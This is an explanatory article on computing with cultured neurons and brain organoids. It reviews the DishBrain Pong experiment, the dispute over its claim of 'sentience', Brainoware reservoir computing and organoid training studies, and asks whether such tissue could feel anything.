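# Computing with living neurons and the possibility of sentience in cultured brain tissue

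## What neuron cultures and brain organoids are, and what sentience would mean in them

Biocomputing uses living cells to process information. In the branch that uses neurons, researchers grow human or rodent nerve cells on a chip covered with electrodes, send them signals as electrical pulses, and treat the cells' electrical activity as the output. The field drew wide attention in 2022, when a team led by Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, published DishBrain, an experiment in which a layer of neurons moved the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Companies now sell such systems or rent out time on them. Because the cells are of the same kind that make up a human brain, scientists and ethicists have begun to ask whether tissue like this could feel anything, and how anyone would find out.

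A neuron culture is a population of living nerve cells in a dish, usually spread in a flat layer. A brain organoid is a thicker, rounder cluster of neural tissue, up to a few millimetres wide, that organizes itself from stem cells. Neuron cultures are usually grown from stem cells too.

### From a skin cell to a neuron

Many of the human neurons in this field are grown from donated skin or blood cells. A skin cell carries the same genes as a neuron, but the genes that would make it a neuron are inactive. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory found that four transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on and off, could undo this specialization. *Advances in three-dimensional modeling of ischemic injury* recounts that the four factors converted mouse skin cells into cells that could become many other types, and that a similar method for human skin cells soon followed. The resulting cells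 are called induced pluripotent stem cells. They keep dividing, so one small donation can supply a laboratory for years.

The next step is to turn the stem cells into brain cells. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, the DishBrain paper, used two methods. One blocks a pair of chemical signals that would otherwise steer the cells towards other tissues, and the cells then become neurons in stages, much as they would in an embryo. The other uses a virus to insert a single gene, NGN2, which turns stem cells into neurons more directly. Cells from the gradual method did not fire in synchronized bursts until about day 73, while the NGN2 cells were typically active between days 14 and 24. The team also used neurons taken directly from the cortex of mouse embryos, which were bursting by day 14.

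### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

In a flat culture, neurons settle on a surface, grow branches and connect densely with their neighbours. A DishBrain chip held roughly a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment. The layer is thin enough for nutrients to reach the cells from the fluid above without blood vessels, and such cultures last for months. The cells stay roughly where they landed and don't form the folded layers or separate regions of a brain.

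An organoid has some anatomy because its cells organize themselves as they develop. *A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids* (Paşca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2022) makes this self-organization a requirement, so a ball of already-formed neurons that mostly stay put is not an organoid. To make an organoid, researchers gather stem cells into a clump, and the cells multiply, migrate and sort themselves into structures that resemble parts of a developing brain. Madeline Lancaster's group published the first cerebral organoids in 2013, using a supportive gel and a rotating vessel. If researchers leave the process unguided, they get a jumble of brain regions and sometimes non-neural tissue. With the right chemicals they can aim for one region, and *Advances in organoid imaging and automated morphometric analysis* lists the hippocampus, cerebellum, midbrain, thalamus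 and cortex among those that laboratories have modelled. A cortical organoid therefore models one part of a brain, which is one reason Paşca and colleagues ask scientists to drop the term "mini-brain".

The most obvious difference between an organoid and a brain is size. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of a meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California, puts today's larger organoids at one to two million neurons, against nearly 90 billion in a human brain. Organoids stay small because they have no working blood supply, so oxygen has to soak in from outside. When one grows past a few millimetres, the cells in the middle starve. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, describe attempts to solve this by pumping fluid through tiny channels, which keeps more of the core alive but does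 not yet reproduce real blood vessels. If someone solves the problem, organoids could become much bigger.

Brain organoids can already be kept alive for years. Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) point out in *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies* that human neurons in most cultures develop at roughly the pace they would in the body, so experiments often run for hundreds of days. According to the Asilomar conference's account, the longest published survival at the time of the meeting was nearly two years. That figure looks out of date, as Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that organoids in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard had reached seven years.

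An assembloid is two or more different organoids placed together so that the neurons of one grow into the other. An organoid combined with another specialized cell type, such as immune cells, also counts. Current assembloids typically join two to four types. The most striking example for the question of feeling is a four-part model of the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain, which Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford built in 2025. According to Zimmer, the researchers applied the molecule that makes chillies hot to the sensory end. The neurons there fired, the signal travelled down the chain, and all four parts fired in synchrony. When the team repeated the experiment with a mutation that makes people unusually sensitive to pain, the synchrony was stronger.

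Even that assembloid has no skin, no muscles and no body whose temperature or hunger it must regulate. It also lacks the rest of a brain, where such a signal presumably becomes felt pain.

### Recording, stimulating and closing the loop

A multielectrode array is a chip with many small electrodes on its surface, on which cells grow directly. When a neuron fires, charged atoms rush across its membrane and change the voltage in the surrounding fluid for about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode detects the change, and software records it as a spike. A small voltage pulse at an electrode can also make the neurons around it fire, so an array can both read from a culture and write to it. It does both coarsely, because one electrode may sit under several cells and a flat chip beneath an organoid touches only the underside.

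An electrical pulse has no meaning until a programmer assigns it one. In DishBrain, Kagan and colleagues encoded information in both the position of the electrode that delivered the pulse and the number of pulses per second. They also decided in advance which patches of the chip would count as "sensory" and which as "motor". These labels existed only in the software and did not affect how the neurons grew across the chip, so any useful firing pattern that appeared later had to come from changes in the network.

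In an open loop, the stimulation follows a fixed program whatever the cells do, which is enough to show that a culture responds. In a closed loop, software reads the culture's activity, works out its effect on some task, and chooses the next stimulation accordingly, dozens or hundreds of times a minute or faster. The culture's firing therefore affects the stimulation it receives. Kagan and colleagues call this "embodiment" because the system has an inside and an outside and receives feedback on how its actions affected the outside. The term overstates what an arrangement of electrodes provides, but the loop matters in practice because a network can hardly learn from the consequences of its activity if there are none. A closed loop is not evidence of feeling, though, since a thermostat also forms one with its room.

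### Responding, learning, intelligence, consciousness and sentience

Much of the argument over neuron cultures goes wrong because people slide between five ideas.

Responding to a stimulus is the least demanding of them. Single-celled organisms do it, and Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, a theory of how sentience evolved, classes them as organisms that sense without being sentient. Retinal organoids react to light, but as Paşca and colleagues say, nobody should conclude that they see. The pain-pathway assembloid belongs here as well, because it models nociception, which is detecting and reacting to something harmful. Biologists distinguish nociception from pain, which is an unpleasant experience.

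Learning is a lasting change in response that comes from experience. It can be measured, which makes it attractive as a sign of sentience, but it also occurs where almost no one suspects a mind. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes experiments in which researchers cut the spinal cords of rats at chest level and trained the animals the next day, to test whether the neurons below the cut could learn a leg response without the brain. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the evidence on pain in fish, Mason and Lavery (2022) list simple learning of this kind among the things a disconnected spinal cord can do, and conclude that it is a poor indicator of sentience.

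The spinal cord is the clearest case of an earlier item on the list without the later ones. Mason and Lavery assume that, in an animal with a brain, experience depends on the brain, but they explicitly don't claim that a brain is necessary for sentience. A cultured network has no separate brain on which its experience could depend, and its cells are often cortical neurons rather than spinal ones. So the rat experiments mean we can't infer that a culture feels from the fact that it learned, but they don't establish that it feels nothing.

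Intelligence is the worst-defined of the five. In *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) cite a roughly fifteen-year-old count of at least 71 definitions. The DishBrain paper uses the word for goal-directed behaviour. By that standard a chess program is intelligent, though few people think it experiences the game. Others object to using the word for this tissue at all. Pașca told Zimmer that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous."

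Consciousness here means having any experience at all, such as what it is like to see blue or smell coffee. A kidney presumably has none. Philosophers call this "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from looser meanings such as being awake or self-aware. No one can yet measure it in a dish. Kagan, Mahlis and their co-authors accept this and contrast consciousness with learning, which can be measured. Their acceptance carries some weight because both lead authors work at Cortical Labs, which would clearly benefit from a test that found no consciousness.

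A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it, such as pleasure or pain. This good or bad quality is called valence. A system could conceivably be conscious without being sentient, if all its experiences were neutral. Mason and Lavery support this distinction by pointing out that people can have some kinds of experience without others. For example, some people cannot feel pain but see, hear and taste normally. Evidence that a culture had some sort of visual experience, if anyone ever found it, would therefore not show whether the culture could suffer.

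Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, notes that some writers use "sentience" for any felt experience and others only for experience that includes pleasure, pain or similar feelings. The DishBrain paper used the word in a much weaker sense than either, close to plain responsiveness, and this started a dispute.

### Why it would matter

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can have duties *to* it as well as duties that concern it. A technician who ruins a liver organoid may have let down the donor or wasted a colleague's year, but hasn't wronged the organoid, because nothing can go well or badly for it. If a thing can feel pain, then something can be bad for it, whether or not anyone else cares. This is the basic idea behind sentientism, the view that moral status depends on sentience.

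Others hold that living human material deserves a certain respect whether or not it can feel, and donors may have wishes about their own cells. But van Till and Bunnik (2024), in *The End of Personification*, observe that discussion of the moral status of organoids centres on their presumed potential for consciousness. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argues that bioethicists should ask about such things as the interests or sentience of new technological entities, rather than whether they are persons, and van Till and Bunnik extend her argument to organoids and flat networks of neurons. Gaillard, Pence and Botbol-Baum (2025), in *Organoid Ethical Typology*, hold that a neural organoid that became sentient would gain some moral status even as a research object, and that laboratories ought to treat it on a par with other sentient research subjects, such as animals. Laboratories would then owe it much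 less than they owe a person, but much more than anyone now owes a computer chip.

### Two questions

The Asilomar participants thought it unlikely that today's organoids feel anything. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential to consciousness in mammals, and they have no senses, no means of acting and no internal environment to regulate. These are decent reasons for doubt, but some of them may stop applying. Laboratories already build assembloids that join cortex to thalamus. An electrode array in a closed loop is a crude substitute for senses and muscles, and providing that substitute is the purpose of biocomputing. Small size is also weak evidence against sentience, since some scientists consider honeybees possibly sentient. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Zimmer that today's assembloids are too simple to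 suffer. Hyun would worry more about memory and continuity of experience, since a larger assembloid might conceivably remember pain signals and dread their return.

The other question is whether the trade in such tissue could grow faster than anyone's ability to tell whether it is sentient. A company can sell a neuron culture as a computer without knowing whether the cells feel anything, as long as it can keep them alive and get useful signals out of them. Hyun is particularly concerned that large arrays of linked organoids built for computing might take on some features of a brain without anyone intending it, and asks, "How would you know that this threshold has been crossed?" The Asilomar participants had no agreed marker. They noted that the field barely existed fifteen years earlier, that hundreds of laboratories now work in it, and that the main professional guidelines for stem cell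 research had gone through three substantial revisions in eighteen years.

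## The DishBrain Pong experiment and the dispute over its claim of sentience

The title of the 2022 DishBrain paper claims that neurons in a dish learn and exhibit sentience. Kagan and colleagues had real but modest evidence of learning. The claim of sentience depends almost entirely on what the word means, and within five months thirty researchers had objected to it in the journal that published the paper.

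### One rally, step by step

DishBrain's version of Pong has one player. A ball crosses a rectangular field at constant speed and bounces off the edges, and a paddle guards one side.

The chip has about 26,000 platinum electrodes, and the system can record from 1,024 of them at once. Kagan's team used eight electrodes for input. The ball's position relative to the paddle determines which electrode pulses, and the pulse rate rises steadily from 4 pulses a second when the ball is at the far wall to 40 when it reaches the paddle's side. Output comes from four other regions of the chip, two for "up" and two for "down". Every hundredth of a second, the software counts the spikes in these regions and moves the paddle in the direction of the pair with more spikes. Few cultures fire evenly across the chip, and uneven firing would drive the paddle to one edge and keep it there, so the software also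 rescales each region's activity around a target of 20 spikes a second.

Suppose the ball is heading for a spot above the paddle. An electrode towards one end of the sensory patch starts to pulse, slowly and then faster. Nearby neurons fire, their activity spreads through the network, and if the "up" patches happen to be more active, the paddle rises. As the paddle comes level with the ball, the pulses move to a different electrode. If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second, and the rally continues. If it misses, the electrodes deliver about five pulses a second at random places and times for four seconds, at 150 millivolts, twice the usual strength. Then, after a pause of about four seconds, a new ball sets off in a random direction.

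An electrode in a system like this may pick up the system's own pulses and register them as neurons firing, which can mislead researchers. In the pilot runs, even the control chips seemed to perform, and the team suspected this kind of leakage. Their first remedy did not work. The second, which ignores signals from the motor patches whenever the system sends a pulse, worked much better.

The pilots also settled which patches would serve as motor areas. An algorithm tried six layouts, favouring those in which the paddle returned more balls, and the team then fixed the layout it had picked most often for chips with neurons. That choice may favour living cultures slightly over the controls, but it can't explain improvement within a session. Kagan and colleagues conclude from the pilots that richer information about the ball improves play, since rallies lengthened from 0.78 hits in the first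 round to 0.90 in the third. But the second round also changed the layouts and introduced the rescaling, so information wasn't the only difference between the rounds.

### Why random pulses should work as a penalty

An animal trainer can use food or a shock. A layer of cortical neurons has no hunger to satisfy, so Kagan's team needed some other reason for the network to change after a miss. They took it from the free energy principle, the theory of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and the paper's last author. According to the principle, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings over time will behave as if it were holding down a quantity, the variational free energy. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, define it in a way that comes, in slightly simplified notation, to this:

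F = −ln p(π) + D[ q(η) ‖ p(η | π) ]

Here π is the state of the system, which consists of its interior and the boundary through which it senses and acts. Friston calls that boundary a Markov blanket. The state of the world outside is η. The first term, −ln p(π), is the surprise, which is larger the rarer the state is for a system of its kind. In the second term, q(η) is the system's "belief" about the world, a probability distribution that its interior encodes over outside states, and p(η | π) is the distribution an ideal reasoner would reach from the same information. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(η) is from p(η | π). It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so the free energy is never less than the surprise.

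The same quantity also equals inaccuracy plus complexity. Inaccuracy is how badly the beliefs account for the input, and complexity is how far they have moved from where they started. Neither version requires the system to think, since a "belief" here is only a probability distribution that one can read off from the system's internal state.

A system can lower F by improving its beliefs, which shrinks D, or by acting to reach less surprising states, which shrinks the first term. Better beliefs cannot remove the surprise of random pulses. If each pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, even perfect beliefs leave a surprise of ln 8 (about 2.1) over where it will arrive, whereas a burst that always takes the same form leaves almost none. A DishBrain culture can reduce the number of random pulses only by getting the paddle in front of the ball, so the theory predicts that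 cultures will drift towards firing patterns that return the ball.

This argument assumes that the network soon comes to treat regular input as normal. Surprise depends on what is normal for the system, and a culture that has grown for weeks without stimulation has seldom received pulses of any kind, so even the regular burst after a hit should be surprising at first. The assumption is plausible, but Kagan and colleagues did not model what their cultures expected, and they list such a model as future work.

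### How well the cultures played

The main experiment compared human and mouse cortical cultures with three controls over 399 sessions. The controls were a chip with fluid but no cells, a living culture that controlled the paddle but received no pulses, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The team compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. The figures below come from the supplementary tables of Kagan and colleagues.

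| Group | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 min | Hits per rally, last 15 min | Rallies without a hit, first 5 min | Rallies without a hit, last 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Fluid, no cells | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| Neurons, no pulses | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 58.5% | 57.0% |
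| Paddle driven by noise | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 53.5% | 55.6% |

Only the two groups of cultures that received pulses improved significantly. Statisticians often measure the size of a difference between groups with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the last fifteen minutes, the human cultures beat the cell-free chips by 0.83, the unstimulated cultures by 1.14 and the noise-driven paddle by 1.68. For mouse cultures, the figures were 0.55, 0.82 and 1.30.

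These are respectable effects, but the play was poor. Human cultures ended up with roughly one more hit every four rallies than cell-free chips, and they missed the first ball nearly half the time. They did not have significantly more long rallies (over three hits) than the cell-free chips (10.6 against 9.3 percent), though the mouse cultures did.

The human cultures also started well below the cell-free chips, by 0.63 on the same scale. About half of their improvement only brought them up to the level where those chips began. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the low start reflects either poor control of the paddle or "exploratory behavior". The second reading is generous, since the scores give no way to tell exploring from failing. Perhaps the first pulses set off bursts that pushed the paddle the wrong way, and the bursts then died down. That could bring a culture back up to the chips'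 level, but it would not by itself explain why the human cultures went past it.

The results rule out a few simpler explanations. A paddle that moved more might hit more balls by luck, but the noise-driven paddle moved the most and scored no better than the other controls. Parking the paddle in a favourable corner would tend to produce both more long rallies and more immediate misses, but the team found that sessions with more of one had fewer of the other. They also put kidney cells, which do not fire, on the chips and found no learning.

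The statistics deserve more suspicion than the controls. The tests count every session as a separate observation, although the 239 sessions of play by living neurons came from just 20 cultures. Sessions from the same culture resemble each other, so the human cultures' improvement is less certain than the paper's p value of about 4 in 10 billion billion suggests. The team also did not randomize the experiments or keep the experimenters from knowing which condition they were running, although it hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

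The comparison between species is weaker still. Human cultures beat mouse cultures by 0.36 in the last fifteen minutes, which the paper offers as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. The comparison used 11 human and 9 mouse cultures, which differed in age and preparation. The mouse cultures also had slightly more long rallies.

The improvement did not last. Over three days of testing, the cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session". Kagan and colleagues say this is to be expected of cortical cells, which are not specialized for long-term memory. But this limits the claim, because learning is supposed to last, and the change in these cultures lasted for only part of a twenty-minute session.

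### What the feedback did

In a second experiment, of 486 sessions, the team varied what happened after a miss. One group of cultures played the standard game. For another group, the pulses stopped for as long as the random stimulation would have lasted, and then a new ball set off in a random direction. The third group got no feedback. The ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on, while the electrodes kept signalling its position.

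In the last fifteen minutes, rallies in the standard game were 43 percent longer than in matched sessions without pulses. They were 21 percent longer when silence followed a miss and 8 percent longer with no feedback. The effect size (Hedges' g) was 0.40 for the standard game over silence, 0.85 for the standard game over no feedback, and 0.32 for silence over no feedback. The cultures improved significantly during the session only in the standard game.

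So information about the ball was not enough, and something about the consequences of hits and misses also mattered. This is the best evidence in the paper that the improvement was more than a warm-up effect. The order of the three results also fits the free energy principle. In the silent version, a miss still leads to an unpredictable serve, which creates less uncertainty than four seconds of random pulses. When nothing interrupts the ball, its path is predictable from the start, and a miss adds no uncertainty.

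The versions differ in several ways at once. The team replaced the random pulses after a miss with silence, but they also removed the regular burst after a hit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. The version without feedback had no fresh serves, which makes it a somewhat different game. A cleaner test would record the pulses one culture received during its game and replay them to a second culture. Both would receive identical stimulation, but the second culture's activity would not affect it. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed between their conditions, and they propose experiments with decoupled or delayed stimulation.

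The researchers also looked for surprise inside the cultures, using the entropy of the firing as a proxy. Entropy here measures how hard it is to predict whether a given cluster of electrodes will register a spike in a given tenth of a second. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and jumped after random feedback. But once they adjusted for the number of spikes, it rose even higher after silence, which led to less learning. Increased entropy therefore can't drive the learning in any simple way. Pulses also arrive up to 40 times a second during a rally and become less frequent or stop when it ends, which would probably change the firing whether or not the network was predicting anything. The researchers called these results "interesting and supportive" but not conclusive.

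### Does the result need the free energy principle?

Kagan and colleagues themselves describe a more ordinary mechanism. Connections between neurons that fire together tend to strengthen (Hebbian plasticity), and rapid stimulation is effective at producing this change. The burst after a hit may therefore stabilize whatever connections are in place, while the strong random pulses after a miss may disrupt them. The network would need no model of the game or preference for hits, because its connections would keep changing until they formed a pattern that returned the ball, and would then tend to stay that way.

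The team presents this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account, and both can be true. But the free energy principle is so general that it is hard to see what result would have counted against it. In Friston and colleagues' version, anything with a boundary and a set of characteristic states will look as if it is minimizing surprise, so we learn little about neurons from finding that a culture fits this description. The specific prediction about random pulses could more easily have failed, and it succeeded, but the Hebbian account predicts the same result.

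A simple alternative explanation, that the cultures were just learning to escape the pulses by changing their firing until stimulation stopped and then settling, fits the results less well. In the silent version of the game, a miss stopped the pulses, so cultures that worked this way should have learned to miss. Instead, the cultures in that version did better than the cultures without feedback.

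Getting better at Pong may not require neurons. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a similar game to a disc of polyacrylamide, a water-filled gel with charged atoms that move in an electric field. Electrodes stimulated one of six regions of the gel according to where the ball was. Other electrodes measured the current at three points, and software put the paddle where it estimated the current to be highest. Charged atoms gather under stimulation within minutes and spread out again much more slowly, so the gel retains a trace of where the ball has been. Over 21 runs, the average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1 in about half an hour. When the researchers scrambled or cut the link between ball and gel, performance was far lower and did not significantly improve.

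The scores are not comparable with DishBrain's, because the gel's paddle covered a third of the field. More importantly, the gel's task was easier because something close to ball-tracking was built into the set-up. Stimulation drew charge towards a place, and the paddle went where the charge was, whereas Kagan's team chose a layout meant to avoid any direct route from input to output. The gel also received no penalty for missing. Its result therefore doesn't explain away what the neurons did, but it does show that a material nobody supposes to have experiences can improve in a closed-loop experiment with controls. Strong told ScienceAlert that the team had shown memory in the gel but had not yet shown learning.

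### Thirty objectors and a reply

Kagan and colleagues proposed in their introduction that the cultures would meet a "formal definition of sentience" by being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took the phrase from Friston and colleagues, who had warned in 2020 that it did not refer to the capacity for subjective experience. Kagan and colleagues cited them for the definition but did not repeat the warning. In their conclusion, they wrote that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

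An AFP news story carried by Medical Xpress (2022) quoted the phrase in its opening sentence without its definition, and most people would take "sentient" to mean able to feel. Other scientists were already playing down the result. In comments the Science Media Centre (2022) published for journalists, neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work "super cool" but unsurprising, and described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses.

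Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) published the formal objection, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, in *Neuron* on 1 March 2023. The letter describes enthusiastic coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists, and argues that the negative reaction was legitimate. It disputes the DishBrain paper's central claim, that the neurons organized themselves to show intelligent and sentient behaviour. According to its declaration of interests, Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote the letter, and the other 28 authors commented on it and signed. Many of them work on learning and decision-making in animals.

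Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) answered the letter in the same issue, in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. Judging by their reply, the letter had also accused them of overselling the work to create a media buzz, using terms without support and neglecting earlier research. They denied wanting to oversell the work and wrote that their use of "sentience" was meant to be "deflationary and principled". In the literature on the free energy principle, "surprise" is a mathematical quantity and a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "sentience" belongs to the same technical vocabulary. They added that a preprint had been public since 2021, and that comments on it had led them to include a clear definition in the final version.

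The DishBrain researchers also conceded some points. They agreed that misunderstandings should not drive the ethical debate, and proposed that papers include glossaries until the field settles on standard terms. They also accepted that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics named, and blamed lack of space. The omission matters because the DishBrain paper claims to be the first to establish goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish, although its reference list includes a 2008 paper by Bakkum, Chao and Potter with "a goal-directed learning task" in the title.

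The reply is right that the technical sense of "sentient" existed before DishBrain and that the paper defined it. But if "sentient" only means responsive to input, then a culture that fires after a pulse is sentient before it has played any Pong, and the title announces something that nobody doubted. For the title to announce a discovery, the word has to mean more than that. The reply also mentions that under 9 percent of responses to the work were negative, according to an automated analysis of their tone. That figure measures how people received the paper, not whether the word was a good choice.

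*Playing Brains* describes a 2022 commentary in which Kagan and others distinguished sentience, which they took to be merely the ability to respond to stimuli, from consciousness. They pointed to people with blindsight, who can respond to objects that they report not seeing. The example shows how little we can learn about experience from responsiveness. Stating the distinction in the DishBrain paper might have prevented much of the dispute. A later study that uses the system, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, credits it with "simple biological intelligence".

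### What the experiment shows about experience

DishBrain counts as sentient under the broadest definition, that of Friston and colleagues, regardless of the Pong results. Their definition requires only that a system have sensory states, meaning a boundary that the outside world can affect and that the interior responds to. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review, describes sentience in this weak sense as following from merely having a Markov blanket. A bacterium would qualify, and so, presumably, would a culture in the no-feedback condition, which learned nothing.

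The DishBrain paper also sets a more demanding standard for sentient behaviour, which requires a system to learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and to infer from its input when to act in a particular way. In the feedback experiment, the cultures' firing changed in a way that depended on the results of earlier firing, which is reasonable evidence for some of the required learning. It is less clear whether the cultures inferred anything, because strengthening after hits and disruption after misses could produce the same scores with no inference beyond what the theory attributes to almost everything. Meeting the standard would also not establish that the cultures feel anything, just as learning in a rat's severed spinal cord does not establish that the cord feels.

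If sentience means having any experience at all, the experiment gives almost no evidence either way. It measured where a paddle went and how neurons fired, and there is no accepted way to infer experience from those measurements. Failure would have been just as uninformative, since a network could conceivably feel something and still be unable to steer the paddle. The ethics paper *Playing Brains* says DishBrain may well not be conscious but raises concerns about refined versions of it, for reasons that depend on a particular theory of consciousness.

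The narrower sense of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, matters most for suffering, and the experiment could not test for it. The cultures came to avoid a strong, disruptive stimulus. In an animal, that would be one reason to suspect pain, though whether avoidance is evidence of pain in a dish is a separate question. Kagan's team chose random pulses because they were unpredictable, and set their strength at a level that should make cells fire whatever their state. Neither property makes a stimulus unpleasant, and the experiment included no measurement that could distinguish a network that found the pulses bad from one whose connections they merely disrupted.

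## Other experiments that trained cultured neurons

Researchers were already connecting neuron cultures to simulated bodies in the 2000s. Steve Potter's group built the "animat", a simulated animal that a culture steered while electrodes fed sensory signals back to it. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes how a team led by Thomas DeMarse used cultures to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. Several of these early systems had no defined goal, or followed fixed rules without learning, according to the 2008 paper *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*. Around that time, Potter, Douglas Bakkum and Zenas Chao were trying to train cultures towards a goal. In 2012 Jacopo Tessadori and colleagues used a culture to steer a robot around obstacles. The robot went further between collisions with closed-loop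 feedback than with an open loop or an empty chip, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*.

The closed loop and the cell-free control were not new in 2022, but DishBrain's use of human neurons was. Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) write in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, a review led by Cortical Labs staff, that early work relied almost exclusively on cells taken directly from animals, usually rodents, and that such cultures typically last for weeks. DishBrain also based its penalty on the free energy principle.

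### Which part of the system learns

Every system of this kind has an encoder, which turns the state of the task into pulses, and a decoder, which turns spikes into a movement or an answer. In DishBrain both followed fixed rules during a session, apart from the rescaling of activity, so any learning had to happen in the cells. In other experiments, a program adjusts the encoder or the decoder during training. The score can then rise even if the cells' responses do not change, so a higher score alone does not show that the cells learned.

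### Brainoware and reservoir computing

In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University Bloomington published Brainoware, which used a brain organoid to recognize speech through a method called reservoir computing. In the standard form of this method, the connections inside the network stay fixed and only the program that reads the network learns, according to *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*. Live Science's *In a 1st, scientists combine AI with a 'minibrain' to make hybrid* calls the organoid the "middle layer".

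Software first converts a sound recording into pulses that differ in timing and position. The organoid fires in response. Its activity outlasts each pulse, so its reaction to a late part of the recording also depends on the earlier parts. The system then measures the firing at each electrode, which gives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ. For each possible answer k, the decoder computes a score:

sₖ = wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + … + wₖₙxₙ + bₖ

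The program chooses the answer with the highest score. To train it, the researchers give it recordings with known answers, and it adjusts the weights w and the constants b to match as many of those answers as possible.

The organoid is useful because a weighted sum is a very limited calculation. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two pulses arrives and "no" otherwise. No weighting of the two pulses gives that result. But if some neuron fires only when both arrive, the decoder can produce the right answer by giving that neuron a large negative weight. A reservoir of many neurons with non-additive responses provides many such combinations for the decoder to use, and none of them needs to have formed for that purpose.

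Brainoware reached an accuracy of 78.0 ± 5.2 percent, according to figures that Li and colleagues reproduce. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* adds that accuracy was about 51 percent before training. Accounts of the task differ. Zimmer writes that eight people each said two vowels and that the computer had to guess the vowel. But the usual test on recordings of Japanese vowels is to identify the speaker, as *In-Situ Optimization of an Optoelectronic Reservoir Computer with Digital Delayed Feedback* explains, and this is probably what Brainoware did. Random guessing would score 50 percent with two vowels and 12.5 percent with eight speakers. So before training, the system was either guessing vowels at about chance or already identifying speakers far better than chance.

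Li and colleagues report that logistic regression, the same simple kind of program that served as the decoder, did significantly worse without the organoid. In a second task, predicting the output of a chaotic equation, the team measured how closely predictions matched the true values. The organoid system scored 0.82, against 0.13 for linear regression alone and 0.54 for an artificial neural network without a memory component. A network with a memory component scored 0.89. An echo state network scored highest, at 0.94, and is the fairest comparison because it replaces the organoid with a reservoir simulated in software.

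Li and colleagues also say the organoid saved 90 percent of the training time, apparently because it needed 4 passes through the data while the artificial network with memory needed 50. But fewer passes don't necessarily take less time. Zimmer reports two days of training for the vowel task, and an ordinary computer can make 50 passes through a small data set very quickly. A reservoir also doesn't have to be alive. The optoelectronic one, built from light and electronics with 50 simulated nodes, had a 6.5 percent error rate in telling nine speakers apart.

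The program alone learned to link firing patterns to answers, but it is less clear how much the tissue contributed to the rise in accuracy from 51 to 78 percent. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that stimulation altered the connections in the organoids, which may have made their responses easier to tell apart. But Kagan and colleagues' 2025 review classes Brainoware as an open-loop system, meaning that the organoid received no signal about whether an answer was right. Any learning in the organoid therefore came from repeated exposure to the stimulation, and it could not have learned to identify speakers in the way the program did.

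A later experiment applied the approach to touch. Researchers converted signals from an artificial fingertip moving over Braille into pulses sent to organoids, and a program classified the organoids' responses. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes this as a study of encoding and decoding, and explicitly not as a test of learning in organoids. That description is accurate, and it would also be accurate in most headlines about Brainoware.

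### Coaching an organoid to balance a pole

The best evidence that training can change an organoid comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Ash Robbins, Hunter Schweiger and their colleagues tested organoids grown from mouse stem cells on the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in control engineering. The controller has to push a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright.

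In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a preprint from December 2024, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues first recorded spontaneous activity to locate neurons. Then they pulsed each one 50 times and noted which others fired within 18 milliseconds, a sign of a direct connection. From this map they chose two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring pairs with strong direct links. The pulse rate at the inputs signalled the angle of the pole, and the firing of the outputs determined the push. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

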